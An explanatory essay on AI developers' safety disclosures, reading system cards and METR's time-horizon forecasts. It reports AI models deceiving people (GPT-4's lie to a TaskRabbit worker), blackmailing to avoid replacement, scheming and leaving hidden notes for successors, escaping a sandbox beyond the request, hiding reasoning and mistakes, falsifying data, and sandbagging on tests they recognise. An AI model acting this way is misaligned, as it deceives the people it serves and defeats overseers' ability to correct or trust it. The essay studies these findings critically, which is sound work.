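Mamirov and colleagues used a quicker method and got very different results. They ran web searches on 50 models and had three language models vote on whether each topic had detailed, superficial or no coverage. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta each scored about 80%, while most developers scored less than 60%.

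xAI can score 14 on one review and 80 on the other because they reward different things. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, which came out before xAI published model cards, and they gave a third of the points to how companies build their models. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety and risk topics. The first review is better for judging what outsiders know about a model's origins, and the second gives a rough idea of which safety topics developers skip.

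The release documents covered deception worst, losing 148 of the 200 available points (74%), with 4 points available for each of the 50 models. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 58% for child safety. The 50 included vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense, so the gap in coverage of deception may be smaller among chatbots.

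### Changes, safeguards and routing

A system card describes a model as it was when tested, but companies keep changing their models after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The GPT-4o system card dated from August 2024, so its results came from an earlier version than the one people were using.

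All 13 companies in the index published a change log, but at least six published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. Without such rules, customers may not know whether they are using the model the company tested.

Companies describe their safeguards more often than they publish evidence that they work. Eight of the 13 companies described the safety measures they had added to the model after its main training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well these measures worked, and none gave outsiders enough information to repeat the tests.

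Routing makes it even harder to tell what users get. An older model answers some requests in place of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and a buyer would want to know how often this happens in ordinary use. Refusal rates on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam are a poor guide to this, because few customers ask as many expert questions about biology and chemistry as those tests do.

### Use inside the company

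A company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before the company releases it and publishes the system card. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that this use carries its own risks, since a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successor by helping to write the training code or generate the training data. California and the EU now require reports to regulators that cover some internal use, but the paper points out that neither specifies which details companies must disclose or make public.

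Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does, so they include publicly available models that also do sensitive jobs inside the company. They want companies to disclose four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them.
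- **Usage:** what jobs they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get them to fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly.

Companies have so far disclosed isolated facts. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development, and that they reported working four times as fast on average. Neither fact shows how much of the work people checked.

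Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that publishing the share of computing that goes to internal models could reveal a company's strategy, that a sudden rise in that share might push rivals to speed up, and that regular testing takes effort. They suggest that companies publish summaries, hold back the sensitive parts for a time, and give the details to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. They recommend new test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner.

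Outside access can uncover new weaknesses. David Rein of METR found several when he spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*. The incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models, and the behaviour included getting around restrictions, falsifying data and hiding mistakes. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and less frequent than they should have been.

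Two months later, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relayed an Axios report that some internal models at the two companies had concealed their reasoning during tests. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Outsiders can't check most of this, because unreleased models usually have no system card.

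### Missing and late cards

Sometimes a company releases a model without publishing a card. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google told TechCrunch in early April that it had tested the model for safety, and that it hadn't published a card because the release was experimental.

The card came out on April 16, 22 days after launch, and was only six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, saw it as part of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Google published a much fuller technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept them.

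Google's explanation was weak. Calling a release experimental may warn users to expect faults, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous once the public can use it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the AI industry's main way of showing what safety testing it has done. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page.

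OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not its best model. It scored well below o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a system card, on SWE-bench Verified, so it was unlikely to pose new catastrophic risks. But businesses that build products on GPT-4.1 need to know how often the model makes things up and how often jailbreaks work on it, and for the first month they had no system card to consult.

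The practice continued that summer. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 without a card and published one about six weeks later.

By September 2026, most new models came with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to Campsie and colleagues. But SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 by Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, and found that only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model. Only nine had one by launch.

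SemiAnalysis's method lowers the rate because it counts different sizes and versions of a model as separate releases, doesn't let the main model's results cover them, and goes back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published system cards. According to Arab 48, the firm warned that a missing result doesn't prove a company did no testing. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Even so, someone choosing a Chinese model will usually have no published safety result for the exact version they plan to use.

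### Why companies leave things out

Competition is the most convincing reason for not disclosing training details, since rivals could learn from a company's computing budget or its choice of data. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably used the most computing power also disclosed the least about it.

Even so, they put more weight on each company's own priorities, because IBM got all 34 points for how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral got none. IBM shows that full disclosure is possible. But its Granite model was small and well behind the leaders, and its business customers want to know where the data came from, so IBM has less to lose from openness than OpenAI does.

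Lawsuits are another reason to keep training data secret. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a published list of sources would help future claimants.

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of filters and monitoring, which attackers could use, but not a model's version history. Companies also apply the argument unevenly. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft. Among them are Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for other omissions.

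The risk of gaming justifies keeping test questions private, but not leaving out the harness, the reasoning effort or the number of attempts, because none of these reveals an answer.

Many of the smaller gaps are probably due to a lack of time and effort. Mamirov and colleagues say that good documentation needs engineers, safety researchers and communications staff to work together, and that they often don't. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. When the researchers sent companies their draft scores, the companies' corrections and additions raised the average by almost ten points, so much of the missing information was easy for companies to supply when asked.

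Marketing best explains which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies released results on what their models could do, but only four released risk results at launch. Strong capability scores attract customers, while risk results can lead to lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues note. Marketing is also the most likely reason companies leave out runs and comparisons, though they are unlikely to admit it.

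Several of these motives apply to internal use. Competition can justify keeping the details from rivals, but it's a weak reason to keep them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that some companies may fear the reaction if people learn how much their models do without supervision. They also accept that confidential reporting wouldn't remove that fear, because a regulator might be alarmed too.

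## Reading safety findings and risk conclusions

Most people hear about safety results as an anecdote, such as a model lying to someone, or as a verdict, such as "low risk", rather than as scores. The anecdotes tend to make models sound more dangerous than the tests showed, while the verdicts can make them sound safer.

An anecdote describes what one model did in one test, so its meaning depends on how the testers set the test up. Six questions cover most of it:

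- What did the testers tell the model to do? If they asked for the alarming behaviour, the result shows an ability and not a tendency.
- What else could the model have done?
- Did people help when it got stuck?
- Did they test the released model or an earlier version?
- In how many runs did the behaviour appear, and out of how many?
- Has anyone seen it in ordinary use?

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

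OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, before releasing the model in March 2023. ARC tested whether the model could keep running without human control by copying itself to other computers, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself.

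In the system card, OpenAI described one of ARC's tests in five bullet points. GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks, with a laughing emoji, whether the sender is a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse, and replies that it is a person with a vision impairment. The worker then provides the answer.

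The story was widely reported within days. Vice ran the headline *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. Business Insider (2023) reported that GPT-4 had "tricked" a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, and The Independent reported in the headline of *‘No, I’m not a robot’* that it had tricked a worker into thinking it was human.

ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published most of the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*, with passwords and the exact wording of some prompts removed. According to the prompt, GPT-4 couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process images. It wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them, but had to solve one to open an account. Its task was to hire a human to open the account and share the login details. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250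 on it.

GPT-4 had no browser. A researcher carried out its commands by typing and clicking, described the resulting page to it in text, and was lenient when the commands were unclear.

The model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker from the list. By 7:28 that evening the worker had opened the account. When the model tried to log in, the site showed it another CAPTCHA. The model planned to hand this to a copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the image either. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote instead that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could.

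GPT-4 then asked the worker for help and had an answer by 8:08. The site then showed a second CAPTCHA. The worker first asked the model whether it was a robot at 8:09, after the second CAPTCHA appeared. The model told the lie about its eyesight, sent the new image and had the second answer by 8:14. It gave the worker five stars, a glowing review and a 10% tip, then went back to the login page. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

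Vice's headline was wrong, because GPT-4 had hired the worker about an hour before it lied. Business Insider's version was half right at best, because the worker had already solved one CAPTCHA without asking any questions, and the lie helped to get only the second answer, which was useless. Business Insider also called the evaluators "OpenAI's Alignment Research Center", although ARC was a separate organisation. The Independent was closest, since GPT-4 did lie about being human.

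OpenAI's excerpt made these mistakes easy to make. Its five bullet points begin with the model messaging a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, and none shows that the researchers had ordered the hire, operated the browser or suggested asking the worker for more help. In the last, the human provides the results, so readers would assume the plan worked.

Futurism made the opposite mistake and reported that the model "was prompted" to hide that it was a robot. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 reasoned this way "when prompted to reason out loud". ARC had told it to write out its reasoning, but the idea of hiding that it was a robot came from the model.

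Even so, GPT-4 did lie. When a person asked directly whether it was a robot, it decided to deceive them, invented a plausible excuse and got further help. The published instructions don't tell it to lie, although the fake name made honesty awkward, and ARC Evals described its general opening prompt but didn't publish the text. This is decent evidence that the model could deceive a stranger to finish a task, and that it sometimes would without being told to.

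The anecdote doesn't show how often this would happen. OpenAI warned that the examples in the card were "cherry picked". ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI noted that ARC hadn't tested the released version, which had improved in some relevant ways. Vice reported both points in the body of its story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* lists the worker as allegedly harmed and doesn't mention the tip or the five stars.

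ARC Evals reasonably let people step in when the model got stuck on something trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models of the day. In its next report, it let people intervene only to get past refusals. Today's models can see images and operate a browser, so a reader who dismisses the whole story because a researcher did the clicking is relying on a weakness that no longer exists.

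### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic described a much more disturbing result in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. From these it could work out that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

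Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and planted the affair that made blackmail possible. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone or to protect itself. When it had more options, it strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

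Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. This is consistent with the 84%, which is the rate in one scenario that testers built to provoke the behaviour. "Rare" covers everything they tried, which by Anthropic's description was dozens of variants of its tests and dozens of hours of human review. The company said the behaviour didn't appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts, based partly on reviews of how people had used the model in trials. Those reviews are weaker evidence than records of millions of customers' conversations would be.

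A reader can't turn the 84% blackmail rate into a risk for users without knowing how often a real assistant has compromising information, a threat to its existence and no other way out. Comparing Opus 4 with older models is more useful. Anthropic found that the older models also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, but that Opus 4 did so more often. If each new model chooses blackmail more often in the same test, something has got worse, even if the test is artificial.

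Reporters included different details of the test. Fortune called it "highly contrived" and explained the model's two options. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* mentioned that the emails were fictional and that the model tried less drastic steps first, but not that the scenario left it only those two options. In February 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* retold the story in an article about a report on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that Opus 4 had been seen "blackmailing developers", although the target was a single fictional engineer.

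| Source | How often | Only two options | Told to consider long-term consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | 84% of runs in one version | Yes | Yes |
| Fortune | "Most" | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | "On multiple occasions" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NDTV | 84% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

NDTV's combination is the most misleading of the three, because a precise percentage reported without the test design looks like a measure of how the model normally behaves.

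The same system card also reported that an early snapshot of Opus 4 schemed more than any other leading model Apollo Research had studied. Anthropic had hired Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, to examine the snapshot, and Apollo advised against releasing it. Fortune and Axios both reported this and made clear that it concerned an early version. Axios quoted Apollo's list of what the model had tried, including writing self-spreading programs and leaving hidden notes for its successors, but ended the quotation before Apollo's remark that the attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice".

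Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's result to that snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. It had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and after restoring the dataset and making other changes, the company judged the problem largely fixed. In most of its tests, Apollo had also told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". These are good reasons not to apply Apollo's warning to the released model. But Anthropic admitted that its explanation accounted for the findings "largely but not entirely", and Apollo had run similar tests on other companies' models, so the artificial setting can't fully explain why this one did worst.

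Similar coverage followed in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for testing. Testers had told an early version of the model to try to get out, so its success was evidence of ability, though many people took "escaped" to mean that it had decided to leave. It also took further steps that nobody had requested, and those are better evidence of how it tends to behave.

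Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how breathless reports of frightening behaviour now tend to be followed quickly by "debunkings" that blame bad programming or poor security. The debunkers are often right about the circumstances, but explaining how a model got into a situation doesn't change what it did there, as with GPT-4's lie.

### When the conclusion is reassuring

A verdict such as "low risk" rarely gets this kind of scrutiny, partly because it contains no story to examine. It usually concludes a long argument, but it doesn't show how strong that argument is.

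In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small, and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

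The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four weaker claims. Anthropic calls the problem "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately bad training and the way it trained these models. Together, these claims can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if a single flaw affects several of them. One such flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

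METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

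METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but whether that conclusion holds for later models depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because training and monitoring work, the conclusion should hold for somewhat better models too, but it weakens with every release if it depends on models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The report covers models up to July 15, 2026. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, although by METR's account the best support for that rating was getting weaker.

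METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the previous report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating in the same area.

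This threshold was still in dispute when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the "low" rating for misalignment and agreed that the model hadn't reached the higher biological weapons threshold. But he rejected Anthropic's conclusion that it hadn't crossed the automated research threshold, because he thought the company couldn't be confident of that given METR's estimate. METR's figure was for a different internal model with fairly similar abilities. If the threshold is a doubling in pace, as in the Opus 5.5 card, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of three doesn't settle whether it was crossed.

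Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what biology score would have triggered the next threshold. Unless a company sets the rule in advance, a reader can't tell whether it is applying its standard or adjusting it.

Sometimes the threshold itself changes. The August report redefines two thresholds, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the weapons threshold used to cover models that significantly help an attacker, and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce human experts. A model below the new threshold might have crossed the old one, so "not reached" in August doesn't mean what it did in February.

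#### Safeguards that were off

A company can also reach a reassuring conclusion because it doesn't know about a problem. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It disclosed in the August report that these filters hadn't worked from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for staff had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no monitoring system recorded the traffic.

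Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear case of malicious use, but it acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filters were still off, and didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk in it. A reader could have checked every line of the argument without finding the gap. Readers can at most ask whether a company has tested that a safeguard is running everywhere it is supposed to, or has only described the safeguard.

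#### Tests that models recognise

A safety test works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic worries about models that can tell they are being tested. Such a model may behave better than usual. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. METR (2026) made test recognition its main objection in its March review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6.

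Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* measured a version of this effect in a blackmail scenario similar to the one in the Opus 4 card. Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it thought it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that a clean result from an obviously artificial test is weak evidence of safety. The gap also complicates the usual dismissal of the blackmail story as contrived, since a contrived scenario may produce less bad behaviour than a realistic one.

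#### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A high safety score also may not mean that a model behaves safely. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic post that includes the line "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

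Anthropic gives the example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to talk about suicide. A model that refused every such conversation would get a perfect score without directing anyone to help. Single-message tests have a similar weakness, because people who want harmful information often work towards it gradually, and a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. When a card reports a refusal rate, readers should also look for how often the model refuses harmless requests and how it performs in longer conversations.

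Even a well-designed test can lose its value if the company trains on something like it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has made models better behaved or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic, for example, attaches no probability to the term "low".

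### Whether candour is punished

Anthropic itself had published the blackmail result. That raises the worry that companies get bad headlines for disclosing bad findings and avoid them by disclosing little, so they all learn to disclose less.

The headlines are certainly bad. The August report led to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese story with a headline about Mythos 5 stopping at nothing, deceiving people and eliminating rivals. The rival was another AI agent, which Mythos 5 shut down in an experiment where several agents competed for resources, and the article explains that the behaviour occurred in controlled, extreme tests. In October, Anthropic's filing for a share offering led to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks in such filings, so that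 headline did not result from a voluntary disclosure.

*Agentic Misalignment* provides the strongest evidence that companies that disclose less avoid bad publicity. Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario on its own and other companies' models and found blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Opus 4 got the headlines in May because Anthropic had run the test and published the result, and nine months later NDTV was still reporting the blackmail as a story about Claude alone.

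A reader who compares two system cards can easily assume that the one reporting fewer problems describes the safer model. If one company reports that its model attempted blackmail and another doesn't mention blackmail, the second company may not have tested for it.

But companies are also criticized for not publishing safety information. In its blackmail story, Fortune pointed out that Anthropic had launched its models with a full safety report, while Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing ones. The 60 British parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind that summer were complaining about a missing card, not an alarming finding.

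Specialists also give credit for disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's failures, including a production training run that had directly trained on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He credited the company for revealing alarming facts that it hadn't been obliged to disclose. Such praise reaches far fewer people than a headline about blackmail, but they probably include many who work on AI policy or might work for Anthropic.

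Many damaging disclosures also get little attention. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the change from "very low" to "low", although the filter failure, described in section 4 of a very long document, was more serious. The same may be true of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Its lead writer, David Robinson, resigned from the company and said publicly that AI developers "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, called the card a scream that things were horribly wrong "for those with ears to hear", which suggests that few people had noticed. Reporters seem to respond more to a vivid story than to a serious finding, so some candid companies are penalized more than others.

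Nobody has shown that Anthropic lost customers because of the headlines. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed long model cards and risk reports among the safety measures that had been very costly to the company commercially. He has an interest in saying so, and in that passage he stressed the detail and effort the documents involve and did not mention bad publicity.

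Anthropic's documents have grown longer since May 2025, which suggests that headlines have not discouraged disclosure. The Opus 4 card was about 120 pages long, with 30 on alignment. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has at least 200, with 49 on alignment. Some of that growth reflects new legal requirements and more capable models, but a company that regretted publishing the blackmail result probably would not have added 19 pages on alignment.

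A company can publish a longer report and still hold back the worst examples, so length is an imperfect measure of candour. Anthropic had Mythos 5 read internal documents and assess how honest the August report was, and published the result. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

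## Using published scores in a forecast

Forecasters use published scores to predict what AI will be able to do next year or in ten years, because these scores are among the few records that go back far enough to show how fast AI is improving. They extend scores into trend lines, combine many tests into one index, ask experts to predict results, and use the results to settle bets. These uses all require scores from different years to measure the same thing, which they often don't.

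The best-known trend line is METR's, which plots each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, while AI companies compete for the top spot.

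### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long people take to complete its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check every answer. METR hires skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

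METR then connects the model to a harness and runs it six times on each task. Software and staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and people rescore those runs. METR now has the model's success rate on each task and the time a person needs to complete it.

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that fall. One way to write it is:

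p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The fitted parameters are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how sharply the chance drops with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance is one half.

METR originally put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Fitting the curve to those two points gives a β of about 0.57. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. A model can therefore complete some tasks far longer than its horizon and fail many shorter ones.

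Two numbers describe the whole fitted curve, and the 80% horizon is calculated from them. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter and the model's 80% horizon can go down.

### What the figure doesn't mean

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx, a METR employee, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson. A month earlier, one of the method's main authors had listed the common mistakes in a note for METR.

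A five-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. Many people misread it as the time the model can work alone, but the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

The model also cannot do half of everything a professional does in five hours. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. They are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

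"Even chance" is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer can't simply hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or more.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at 16 hours or more, and alarmed posts spread on social media. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software. He also rejected the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" the chart, arguing that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95% success.

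Marcus was right about what the chart covers, but wrong to expect a stricter success rate to fix it. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and it had only 228 tasks in total.

### From one estimate to a date

METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose a forecaster wanted to know when a model would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and assumed that horizons double every seven months. The wait in months is:

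7 × log₂(167 / current horizon)

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 6.5 | 46 | September 2029 |
| 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | 36 | November 2028 |
| 20 h 25 min | 3.0 | 21 | August 2027 |

Uncertainty about one model's horizon spreads the forecast over two years. The note's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The pace of improvement is much easier to measure because horizons have grown so much. GPT-2, from February 2019, could do tasks that take a person between half a second and three seconds. A line from three seconds in 2019 to Opus 4.5's central estimate 81 months later gives a doubling time of about 6.5 months. Using the bottom of the Opus 4.5 interval gives 7.3 months, and using the top gives 5.6. The elevenfold uncertainty about Opus 4.5 therefore changes the doubling time by less than two months.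 METR has also measured many models in between, and their random errors partly cancel out.

Some errors affect every model in the same way. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse because it changes the slope. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

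*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to test several of these errors. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error the size of the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

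However, a well-measured slope only describes the past, and forecasters disagree about whether it will continue. Some expect the doublings to get faster, because an AI that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with a setting for this. According to METR's note, changing that setting alone moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

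### New tasks and new numbers

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which made a small difference.

The estimates for several models changed considerably:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
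|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line got steeper. Measured from 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed. At the faster pace, the wait from the central Opus 4.5 estimate is 22 months instead of 36, about the same difference as starting from the top of the interval would make.

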